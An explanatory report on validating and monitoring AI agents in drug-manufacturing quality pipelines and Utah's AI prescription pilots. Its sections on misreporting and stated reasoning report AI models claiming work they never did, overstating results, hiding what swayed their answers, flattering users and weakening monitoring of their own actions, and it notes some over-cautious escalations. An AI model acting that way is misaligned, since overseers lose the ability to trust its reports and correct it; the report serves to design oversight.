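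Originality determines which of the pipeline's files count as evidence. MHRA defines the original record as the first capture of the information, plus whatever else is needed to reconstruct the activity. For a retrieval, that is the request the agent sent and the data the database returned. The agent's summary comes later and is only as accurate as the agent's reading of the data. The FDA does not let analysts write results on scrap paper, copy them into a notebook and throw the paper away. Saving the agent's summary and deleting the retrieved data would be much the same.

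The case may contain more than one layer of original data. If the classifier reads only a summary that the retrieval step wrote, the manufacturer must keep that summary too, since the label was based on it. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) calls for similar traceability in AI-drafted safety reports, so that a pathologist can see which datasets, publications and decision rules each section is based on.

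Automatic retries can easily make a record incomplete. Suppose the classifier labels a particular high-risk report as low-risk in one run out of five. To keep cases from getting stuck, an engineer writes a script that runs the classifier up to three times and accepts the first label that lets the case close. The report's chance of closing rises from 20% to 49% (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). If the system saves only the last run, the file will show one classification and no sign that the runs disagreed. Even if nobody meant to deceive anyone, this is testing into compliance, which means repeating a test until it passes. For this reason, the FDA requires laboratories to keep failed and invalidated results with the batch record and to investigate aborted runs.

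To reconstruct the isolator decision, the manufacturer would need to keep:

- the deviation report as the operator first submitted it;
- the model version, settings and instructions for each step;
- every request the agent sent to another system, with the exact values in it;
- every response, including errors and the version of each document;
- every run, including those that the software repeated or abandoned;
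- the result of each automatic check, and each change to the case's status.

A conventional program needs less, because an engineer can often rerun it on the saved inputs.

### Audit trails designed for human users

In the United States, the main requirement for audit trails is in Part 11, the FDA's rules on electronic records. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires the computer to generate the trail and to record "operator entries and actions" independently, so analysts can't write their own trail. A change must not hide the earlier entry, so if someone changed a label from "high" to "low", both labels would remain visible. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

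An audit trail is of little use if the people whose actions it records can edit it. The FDA recommends that the system's administrators be independent of those responsible for its contents. The European Commission's 2025 draft revision of Annex 11 says that people doing GMP work should have no administrative privileges and no more access than their job requires. The pipeline's accounts should therefore be able to read batch records and update deviation cases, but not edit batch records, change their own permissions or alter the log. AI companies have already reported agents that weakened the monitoring of their own actions.

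Someone also has to review the audit trail. The FDA compares this to looking at the crossed-out entries on a paper record, and gives the job to whoever reviews the rest of the record. If nobody reviews the deviation file any more, nobody is assigned to review its audit trail either.

The current Annex 11, from 2011, only asks companies to consider an audit trail on the basis of risk. The draft would require one in any system where users can change data, settings or access rights. The trail would have to show who changed what and when, and the system would have to prompt the user for the reason. A written procedure for reviewing the trail would set out who the reviewers are, what they examine and when. The reviewers could not have taken part in the work, and they would have to finish before batch release unless the company could justify finding unwarranted changes later.

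That last requirement could put a person back into the process. If the isolator case was relevant to the release of batch 208, an independent reviewer might have to look at the case's audit trail before the release, even though nobody had approved its label. The draft encourages companies to use software to help with these reviews, but it assigns the reviews to "personnel".

However, the draft requires the trail to log "all manual user interactions", and no person worked on the isolator case between the operator's report and its closure. Read literally, the rule might not require any entry for the agent's work. The draft's glossary defines the trail more broadly, as a record that should let people reconstruct how a record was created, changed or deleted. PIC/S's 2021 guidance has the same ambiguity, since it refers to recording manually initiated processes in one place and calls for a record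 of all activities within the system in another. In their review of existing guidance, Burugupalli and colleagues found that many documents mention audit trails but few explain how to reconstruct an agent's intermediate steps. The manufacturer should log those steps even if the final text doesn't require it, because it could not investigate its own errors without them.

A companion draft, PIC/S's *Chapter 4* on documentation, deals with AI more directly. It would make the manufacturer accountable for the integrity of any record that AI produces or processes. The manufacturer would also have to treat all data used in a quality decision as raw data, including the copy of batch 207's record that the agent received. In May 2026, slides from the Irish medicines regulator, HPRA (2026), still listed Chapter 4 and Annex 11 as drafts.

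In *Submission of comments on Annex 11 Computerised Systems*, ISPE complains that the new documents are inconsistent with each other and asks for Annex 11 to use "ALCOA++". This newer version of the list adds "traceable", meaning that people can follow the data's history, and this is probably the hardest element for an agent to meet.

### Three records of one decision

An agent's file usually mixes three kinds of text that deserve different degrees of trust. In the isolator case they might look like this:

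| Record | What produces it | Contents | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure log | The database and the servers that run the agent | A request for the batch on the line at 14:05, and the record of batch 207 in reply | What the agent requested and received |
| Agent's account | The agent, after finishing | "Reviewed the batch record and the gauge's maintenance history. No product was exposed." | What the agent reported |
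| Stated reasoning | The model, while working | "Filling ended at 13:05, before the pressure fell, so the risk is low." | What the model wrote before choosing a label |

In this example, the log contains no request to the maintenance system, so the agent did not review the gauge's history through any channel the manufacturer records. A short program could find such discrepancies by comparing the documents named in each summary with those the log lists as opened. PIC/S similarly expects companies that rely on data summaries to show that they have checked the summaries against the raw data.

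The three records are easy to confuse because an agent can also write to a log. If the agent sends the logging system a message that it has checked the maintenance history, the entry will have a reliable time stamp, but this only proves when the agent sent the message. The manufacturer should label such entries as statements by the agent and keep them separate from entries that the database generates automatically.

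MHRA's rules allow a second person, a scribe, to record work as it happens when the worker can't stop to write, for example in a sterile area. The record must identify both people, and the worker should countersign it if possible. If one model acts and another writes the summary, the file should likewise identify both. But a countersignature from the first model would add little, because it would only be another statement by a model.

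### When an agent misreports its own work

Agents sometimes report work they have not done. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the AI research laboratory Transluce, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code in tests where it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside the chat. When users questioned its claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

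More recent models have overstated the results of work they did do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups.

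The manufacturer can't infer from either example how often its own agent would misreport a routine deviation. Inventing a training method is much harder than looking up a batch record, and an agent may be more inclined to exaggerate after failing. But the false statements in both examples made the work look better, and errors of that kind are the least likely to reach a person in the deviation pipeline. The manufacturer could measure the rate by disconnecting the maintenance database for 100 test cases and counting the summaries in which the agent still claimed to have checked it.

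### Does the stated reasoning show the cause?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text would greatly help investigators if it showed what determined the label. Researchers call reasoning that does this "faithful".

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. They then looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently influenced by the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so length is no reason to trust an explanation.

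A deviation report can contain a hint that influences the model's decision. If the operator wrote "probably just the ventilation again", that phrase might lead the model to classify the deviation as low-risk, while its stated reasoning discussed only pressure limits and batch times. An investigator who relied on that reasoning would look for the fault in the wrong place.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models on questions without planted hints. They asked whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two and asked again. A model that answered "yes" both times had contradicted itself, and the researchers checked whether it did so systematically and with plausible arguments each time. They found this pattern in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with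 its reasoning mode on.

The second study's low figures are compatible with the first study's high ones because the studies counted different cases. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where something had swayed the model, and measured how often it admitted this. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all question pairs, most of which probably gave the model no reason to go wrong. A pipeline might therefore produce misleading reasoning in very few of its 10,000 cases, but in a large share of the cases where an irrelevant detail decided the label. Investigators would most need to understand those cases.

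Stated reasoning is more reliable when a model needs it to reach the answer. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that models almost always revealed their use of a clue when it was too complicated to use without writing out the steps. In the deviation pipeline, the reasoning would therefore probably include a calculation of how long the pressure stayed below its limit. A tendency to rate reports lower if they lack the word "sterile" might never appear there, because it needs no calculation.

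Explanations that a model gives afterwards are weaker evidence still. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

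People also invent reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, so the manufacturer shouldn't hold the agent to a standard that the specialist could not meet. But an inspector can interview the specialist six months later, ask why they ignored the start time of batch 208, and compare the answer with a colleague's. If the inspector asks the agent, a new run of the model will write a plausible answer based on the old file, which is the only information it has about the original decision.

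The three models with figures in these studies are all more than a year old, and newer ones may be more faithful or less. The manufacturer can test its own model by inserting phrases like "probably just the ventilation again" into copies of reports, finding the labels that change, and counting how often the reasoning for those labels mentions the phrase. Until it has done so, it should treat stated reasoning as a lead for investigators to follow and not as a record of the cause. The draft Annex 11 requirement to give a reason for every change is also of limited value here, because a language model will always produce a reason when required to, whether or not it is the real one.

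### "Everything is in the log, so anyone can check"

A complete log is necessary for reviewing an AI system's decisions later, but it is far from sufficient. This weakens the argument, which a company may make, that it loses little by removing a human checkpoint because someone could review any decision from the log.

One difficulty is volume. If the pipeline generated 60 log entries per case and handled 40 cases a day, it would produce 2,400 entries daily. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day, and ten seconds is not long enough to check a batch record. MHRA does not ask reviewers to examine every keystroke, and the draft Annex 11 says that reading every entry may not be effective.

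Companies can instead use an exception report, a validated search for entries they have defined in advance as abnormal. For the pipeline, these might include repeated classifications, missing documents and unapproved model versions. The search would catch the engineer's retry script only if the company had included repeated classifications in its definition.

Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (CAPA stands for corrective and preventive action) gives an example, by the consultant Kayla Britt, of a failure that such a search could miss. An AI agent reads batch records and sends only the exceptions to quality staff. It compares a result with the limit in a current, approved document, but the document is for a different strength of the product. The result falls within that limit, so the agent raises no exception and the quality unit approves the record. Every entry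 in the log would look normal.

Britt points out that recording "the agent missed the excursion" describes what happened without giving its cause. Likewise, in the isolator case, if the log shows only that the agent opened batch 207, investigators can't tell whether it asked about the wrong time or got the wrong reply to a correct request. If the log also includes the exact request, they can see that the agent asked for the batch on the line at 14:05, so the fault lies in the database search. Further investigation might show that the search covers only finished batches, and the record of batch 208 was still open. The manufacturer could then correct the search to prevent the error from recurring.

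If the agent had requested 13:05 instead, the log would have shown that it used the wrong time but not why. Investigators could repeat the run with small changes to the report, but they might never find a cause they could remove. They would then need a control that caught the error whatever its cause, such as checking the event's time against the alarm system.

A careful reviewer could read the whole isolator file and find nothing wrong, because each step follows from the one before. They would have to open the line's production schedule, which the agent never consulted, to learn that batch 208 had started at 13:40. A reviewer can use the log alone to check whether the agent's account matches its actions, but needs a separate source to discover that the agent acted on the wrong facts.

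Finally, a decision may go unreviewed even when its record is available. Part 11 requires the company to keep the audit trail and make it available to the FDA, but an inspector may not ask for this file for years, if ever. By then patients may have received batch 208. The manufacturer therefore needs to name the people who will check closed cases, give them time during working hours and access to the production schedule, and let them reopen a case before the batch leaves the site.

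## Removing review in stages and keeping control after release

An organisation can remove a checkpoint in stages. In the first stage, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. In the second, decisions take effect immediately and a person reviews all of them afterwards. In the third, people review only a sample.

In the deviation pipeline, the second stage is fairly safe if the specialist reads each closed case before the batch leaves the site, because a wrongly closed case can still be reopened. The same stage is riskier in medicine, because a patient may start taking a drug before anyone reviews the prescription.

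### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing the staged removal of human review with real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain state rules for a company. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four medical pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 and renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The patient photographs the bottle or label, and the system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose or renew controlled substances.

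The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the stages. A physician reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts give different thresholds. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first stage as 250 requests in each group of medicines. If 2% of patients were renewing a blood thinner, physicians would see about five of those renewals in a single count of 250 patients, but 250 if each group had its own count. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, which would mean about 100 reviews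 instead of 1,000.

The agreement lists benchmarks for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no acceptance criteria. In April the state promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next stage, but didn't give a numerical threshold. Another benchmark is the share of requests the AI approves, which would also rise if the AI became less careful.

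Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved. The second review could therefore only raise the agreement rate, even though a second physician might have objected to some of the 91% of renewals that the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the AI had not asked about.

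The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. When it escalated cases for clinical reasons, physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients whom the AI had turned away needlessly, but it might also lead the AI to approve some cases it had been right to escalate. The earlier reviews would provide little evidence about these additional approvals, so the count of reviewed patients should restart after such a change.

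By the end of September, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic takes these figures from an October investigation by the radio station KUER. The company reports no adverse events. Volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state, and in 13 of the reviewed renewals both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. The disagreement rate would be about 0.6% if reviewers had read all 2,317 requests, and over 2% if they had read only those the AI completed. These disagreements do not show that patients were harmed, but the absence of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety. The agreement requires Doctronic to report the adverse outcomes it learns about, and a patient who feels worse after two months on an outdated dose may never connect this with the renewal.

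### The dispute over what a renewal involves

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, raised a similar objection in comments to Fortune (2026).

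The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This was a good answer for the first stage, but the board's objection applied mainly to the later stages.

A critique in JAMA Internal Medicine, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, concerns the information available to the AI. Patients on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, need regular blood tests, and public documents do not show that the AI has access to the results. If it doesn't receive a result, its rules can't escalate a case because of it. The AI does ask patients whether they have had the right tests, but they may not remember or may not know the results. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered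 whether to require access to health records, and compared the pilot with ordinary renewals, where clinicians may not have the full record either. That comparison is fair, but matching current practice may not be good enough, as with the specialist who misses 60 high-risk reports.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, regards the pilot's staged physician review as a meaningful safeguard, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

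### What 100 or 500 clean cases would show

Nolla Health's pilot, approved in October 2026, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app that examines photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and scores the severity of the acne. The app treats only mild to moderate acne, with drugs applied to the skin, and refers severe or complicated cases to a doctor.

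This pilot also has three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then reviews those for patients 101 to 500 after the AI has issued them. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the reviewers found no errors, the rule of three would give these upper limits on the error rate at 95% confidence:

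- after 100 patients, 3 ÷ 100 = 3%;
- after 500 patients, 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%.

For a mild skin treatment, an error rate below 0.6% may well be acceptable. But the limit holds only if the AI stays the same throughout the test. If engineers corrected a fault after the 300th patient, only the next 200 would count as tests of the new version, and the limit would rise to 1.5%. The reviewers must also recognise every error, which is difficult if they see the AI's answer first and have only the same photographs as the AI.

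The first 500 patients are real customers in the order they arrive, so they are better evidence than hand-picked cases. They may still differ from later patients, because people who try a new medical app in its first weeks may be younger or more confident about describing their symptoms. Rare cases are a bigger problem. If 2% of applicants have rosacea, which can resemble acne but often needs different treatment, the first 500 would include about ten people with it. Even if the AI handled all ten correctly, it could still be wrong in as many as 26% of rosacea cases.

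The deviation pipeline would reach Nolla's 500-case threshold in two and a half weeks, after only about ten high-risk reports. The manufacturer should therefore base each stage on the number of high-risk reports, and get most of its evidence from a test set before the first stage begins. The stages can reveal problems that don't show up in old files, such as operators writing vaguer reports once they know nobody will phone them.

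### Autonomous diagnosis in eye clinics and radiology

The eye-screening system IDx-DR took a different route to autonomous use, with a large trial before release. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. If it finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends screening the patient again in a year, and no doctor needs to look at the images.

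Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care sites. Before the trial, the developers froze the software and set two main thresholds for it to meet, detecting at least 85% of patients with disease and correctly clearing at least 82.5% of those without it. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a short training course. An independent reading centre decided which patients had the disease, using more detailed images that IDx-DR did not receive.

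The system detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018. Only 198 of the 819 patients in the analysis had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true rate could have been below the 85% threshold. The FDA has since authorised competing systems, beginning with EyeArt in 2020.

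Utah's pilots lack this trial's numerical thresholds and its better source of truth. Doctronic's physicians judged the AI mainly from information the AI had collected. In the deviation pipeline, the equivalent of the reading centre would be a panel of experts with access to the production schedule and the maintenance log.

Radiology offers a closer parallel to the pipeline, because the software closes only the cases it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to a person. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European certification for ChestLink, which writes reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports.

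That caution limited how much work ChestLink could save. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8% of all the X-rays. It also cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. This share was high partly because nearly three-quarters of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. At a clinic with mostly healthy patients, it would be much lower even if the software performed no better.

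In a second Danish study, from 2024, Plesner and colleagues tested a different commercial tool at several settings. At settings where it caught at least 98% of the X-rays that needed a radiologist's attention, the tool could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the others. It missed critical findings no more often at those settings than the radiologists' reports had, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Comparing only the number of errors would not reveal this, so a manufacturer should also ask experts to grade the severity of each miss.

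### The validated state and change control

IDx-DR's authorisation covered a particular version of the software used with a particular camera. A new camera might produce slightly different images, and the trial would then no longer show how well the system worked. Drug manufacturers say a system is in a "validated state" while their documented evidence still applies to the system as currently configured and used.

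They maintain that state through change control. Someone proposes a change in writing, and others assess what it could affect, decide which tests to repeat, and approve the results before the change takes effect. Annex 11 already requires this for computerised systems. Draft Annex 22 would extend it to the whole process around an AI model, including physical objects that the model receives as input. If a supplier changed the shape of a vial, for example, the manufacturer would have to consider whether to retest its inspection model.

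For the deviation pipeline, change control has to cover the model, its instructions, its tools, the confidence threshold and the databases. It should also cover the form operators use to report deviations. If someone replaced a free-text box on the form with a menu that defaults to "no product exposed", operators in a hurry might leave the default in place. The pipeline would then close cases on false information, even though its software hadn't changed.

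Agents also require control of their orchestration, which is how a system orders its steps and passes information between them. Burugupalli and colleagues found that existing guidance covers change control in general but does not specify how to control changes to orchestration. If an engineer shortened the summary that the retrieval step sends to the classifier, every component would still pass its own test, but the classifier might no longer receive the batch's start time.

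Doctronic's agreement shows how planned improvements can conflict with staged review. The company has to follow its written proposal and get written approval for changes to it. But the proposal includes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training, so the AI that physicians check in the third stage could differ considerably from the one they approved in the first, without any breach of the agreement.

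### Hosted models that change without warning

Change control depends on the manufacturer knowing when something changes. The manufacturer may not know when a hosted model changes, because the model runs on a vendor's computers and the vendor can update it under the same product name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the deviation pipeline, a model with that tendency might give more weight to an operator's remark that the problem was "probably just the ventilation again".

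Many vendors also offer dated versions that they promise not to change. A manufacturer should use one of these, though it will have to switch when the vendor eventually retires that version. The manufacturer also has to control changes to its own systems. If the alarm database switched from local time to Greenwich time, a factory in another time zone could retrieve the wrong batch records even though the model was the same.

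Even an unchanged version of a model can behave differently if the computers running it develop a fault. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which described three faults that had degraded Claude's answers since August. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third interfered with how the software selected the most probable next token.

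Anthropic had not changed the models themselves, so a customer who compared the version name with the approved list would have found nothing wrong. The company's own evaluations also did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

A fault that affects a small share of model calls can affect a larger share of cases in a pipeline. If each of the deviation pipeline's five steps calls the model once, and 0.8% of calls go wrong independently, about 3.9% of reports (1 − 0.992<sup>5</sup>), or one or two a day, will contain a degraded answer. Most might still get the right label, but nobody would know which reports to check unless the vendor could identify the affected requests.

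A manufacturer can avoid vendor updates by running an open model on its own computers. It would then have to find similar faults itself, probably with fewer engineers than Anthropic has. Either way, it needs to test the working pipeline regularly as well as record the version.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a significant modification to an authorised medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

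The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan for changing a device have three parts. The maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the criteria the update must meet. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination. For example, an eye-screening company might plan to retrain its software for a second camera and require the new version to match the original's accuracy on patients photographed with both cameras.

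The plan limits which improvements the maker can make later. Changes must keep the device within its intended use, so software that screens for diabetic retinopathy could not start diagnosing glaucoma under the plan. The maker also can't release an update under the plan if it fails its test.

The deviation pipeline is not a medical device, but its manufacturer could use the same method internally for the day when its vendor retires a model. The plan might require the new version to:

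- miss no more than two of 628 high-risk reports;
- meet a separate limit for each type of site;
- run beside the old version for four weeks without closing any cases, while specialists examine every report on which the two disagree.

If the new version failed and the old one was no longer available, specialists would go back to approving every case. The manufacturer should also replace some of the test reports each time, so engineers don't tune new versions to the old reports.

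Such a plan can't cover unannounced changes. Doctronic's continuous improvement programme would fit this approach better if its proposal listed the permitted changes and set a test and pass mark for each.

### A weekly sample for the deviation pipeline

Performance can also decline when nobody changes the system. The factory may introduce a new product, or new staff may describe familiar problems in different words. Engineers call such gradual changes drift. Manufacturers need to detect drift after release, most obviously by having a specialist read a random sample of closed cases.

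Suppose drift causes the pipeline to wrongly close 10% of high-risk reports, which is 20 of the 10,000 reports a year, or 0.2%. A specialist reads 20 random cases every week. For simplicity, treat every report as a closed case:

**chance of finding a wrong closure in a given week = 1 − 0.998<sup>20</sup> ≈ 4%**

On average, the specialist would take about 25 weeks to find the first wrong closure, and by then the pipeline would have made about ten. The wait would have a 5% chance of exceeding 75 weeks. These figures assume that the specialist recognises every wrong closure they read. If they recognised only half, the average wait would be about a year.

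Reading more cases would help, but choosing them better takes less work. An ordinary program could pick out reports with warning signs that don't depend on the model's label, such as an alarm within an hour of a batch change, a missing document, or a recently introduced product. Suppose these make up 10% of all reports but contain 80% of the wrong closures. If the specialist reads 15 of them each week and five from the rest, the weekly chance of finding a wrong closure rises to about 22%, and the average wait to find one falls to less than five weeks.

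The improvement depends on choosing the right warning signs. If the selected group contained only 10% of the wrong closures, the new sample would do no better than the random one. The five cases from the rest are meant to show, over time, whether the program misses a type of error.

The manufacturer can also test the pipeline with reports whose correct labels are already known. Suppose it picks ten different high-risk reports from a large collection each week and treats two misses as a warning. A pipeline that misses 10% of high-risk reports would trigger the warning in 26% of weeks, or about once every four weeks. One that misses 1% would trigger it about once every four and a half years.

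| Weekly check | Chance of a warning in a week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random cases | 4% | 25 weeks |
| 15 cases with warning signs and 5 others | 22% | 5 weeks |
| 10 known high-risk reports, with a warning at two misses | 26% | 4 weeks |

The known reports need no expert reading, and they work well for finding a silent change in the model or a server fault. But because they are old, they can't reveal that operators have started to write differently, so the manufacturer also needs the sample of live reports.

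Neither check is likely to find a fault quickly at a single small site, like the one Bhandari's client found only in a periodic review, but counting escalations at each site can. Suppose a site sends 1,000 reports a year, and the pipeline normally escalates 90% of its high-risk reports and 5% of the others. That is 67 escalations a year, or about five every four weeks. Four weeks without any would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. If the manufacturer had ten such sites, it could expect roughly three false alarms in four years, which is a small burden for finding such a fault within a month or so. The count would not help if the pipeline kept escalating the usual number of reports but chose the wrong ones.

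### When to restore human review

A warning is useful only if the manufacturer has already decided what to do about it. Otherwise, staff under pressure to release a batch may treat the first bad result as a fluke. The manufacturer could set these triggers before it removes the checkpoint:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The sample contains one high-risk report that the pipeline closed | The specialist reopens similar cases and approves all new ones from that site |
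| The sample contains two within 13 weeks | The pipeline stops closing cases at every site |
| The pipeline misses two of the ten known reports in a week | The pipeline stops closing cases at every site |
| A site has no escalations for four weeks | The specialist reads that site's recent closures and approves new ones until the cause is clear |
| Someone changes the model, instructions or tools outside the approved plan | The pipeline stops closing cases until it passes its tests again |

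The first two responses differ because one wrong closure is not strong evidence of a general decline. Even if the pipeline missed an acceptable 1% of high-risk reports, a wrong closure would turn up in the sample with warning signs about once every ten months. The chance of finding two within 13 weeks is only about 4% at that miss rate, but 82% if the rate has risen to 10%.

These responses require specialists who can still do the work. If the manufacturer has moved them to other jobs, it can stop the pipeline but can't classify the 40 reports that arrive the next day. It could keep them in practice by having them label some reports each week without seeing the pipeline's answer, which would also improve the sample. The manufacturer also needs enough trained people to cover a stoppage of several weeks, or authority to hold batches until somebody has read the reports.

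Restarting the pipeline should be harder than stopping it. After a 10% miss rate, one week in which it labels all ten known reports correctly is weak evidence of improvement, because a pipeline that still missed 10% would get the same result 35% of the time. If engineers have changed something to correct the fault, the pipeline has to pass the original acceptance test again with new reports, and then repeat the stage in which a specialist reviews every closed case.

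## Responsibility for decisions nobody reviewed

Suppose the deviation pipeline, now running without its specialist, wrongly closes the isolator case as low-risk, and vials from batch 208 make patients ill. An inspector asks who was accountable. The inspector could be asking any of three questions, and removing the specialist's review changes the answer to only one of them.

| Question | With the specialist | Without the specialist |
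|---|---|---|
| Who approved closing this case? | The specialist | Nobody |
| Who approved the pipeline? | The quality unit | The quality unit |
| Who is liable for the harm? | The manufacturer, and possibly others | The manufacturer, and possibly others |

A company that has removed its reviewers remains accountable in the sense that it is liable. It would be just as liable if it had never tested the pipeline, so its claim to be accountable does not show that anyone checked the case or the system.

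### What Purolea's AI agents wrote

The FDA has dealt with these questions in one enforcement case. In October 2025 it inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which are the standing instructions for making each batch. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), addressed to the firm's owner and dated 2 April, has a section on the inappropriate use of AI. The FDA found that the firm had failed to review the AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance.

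Purolea had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

That explanation was no defence. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), people in positions of authority at regulated firms have a legal duty to make sure their products and processes comply, and the law presumes that they know their responsibilities. The letter adds that a firm is responsible for the quality of its drugs whatever agreements it has with contractors. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could not pass that responsibility to the vendor of its AI model. Whether an injured patient could also claim compensation from the vendor depends on each country's liability law.

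Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

This requirement might not have prevented the missing validation. A reviewer could check every document the agents wrote, find each one accurate, and still not notice that something was missing. The trade article *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (BioPharm International, 2026) similarly warns that an AI-written production record can omit a required check and still read fluently. To notice such an omission, a reviewer has to know the rules already. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought no one at Purolea knew enough about GMP to recognise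 when the AI was wrong.

### How far the letter reaches

Read literally, "any output" would include every label the deviation pipeline produces, so the manufacturer could never remove its specialist. One letter is weak support for such a broad requirement. The FDA's manual describes warning letters as "informal and advisory". They state the agency's position without committing it to enforcement, and this one is about what Purolea must do if it resumes production.

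Purolea was also an extreme case. Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA would have had many violations to cite even if the firm had never used AI. The letter mentions no testing of the AI agents, so it is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a manufacturer that had tested its pipeline on hundreds of high-risk reports.

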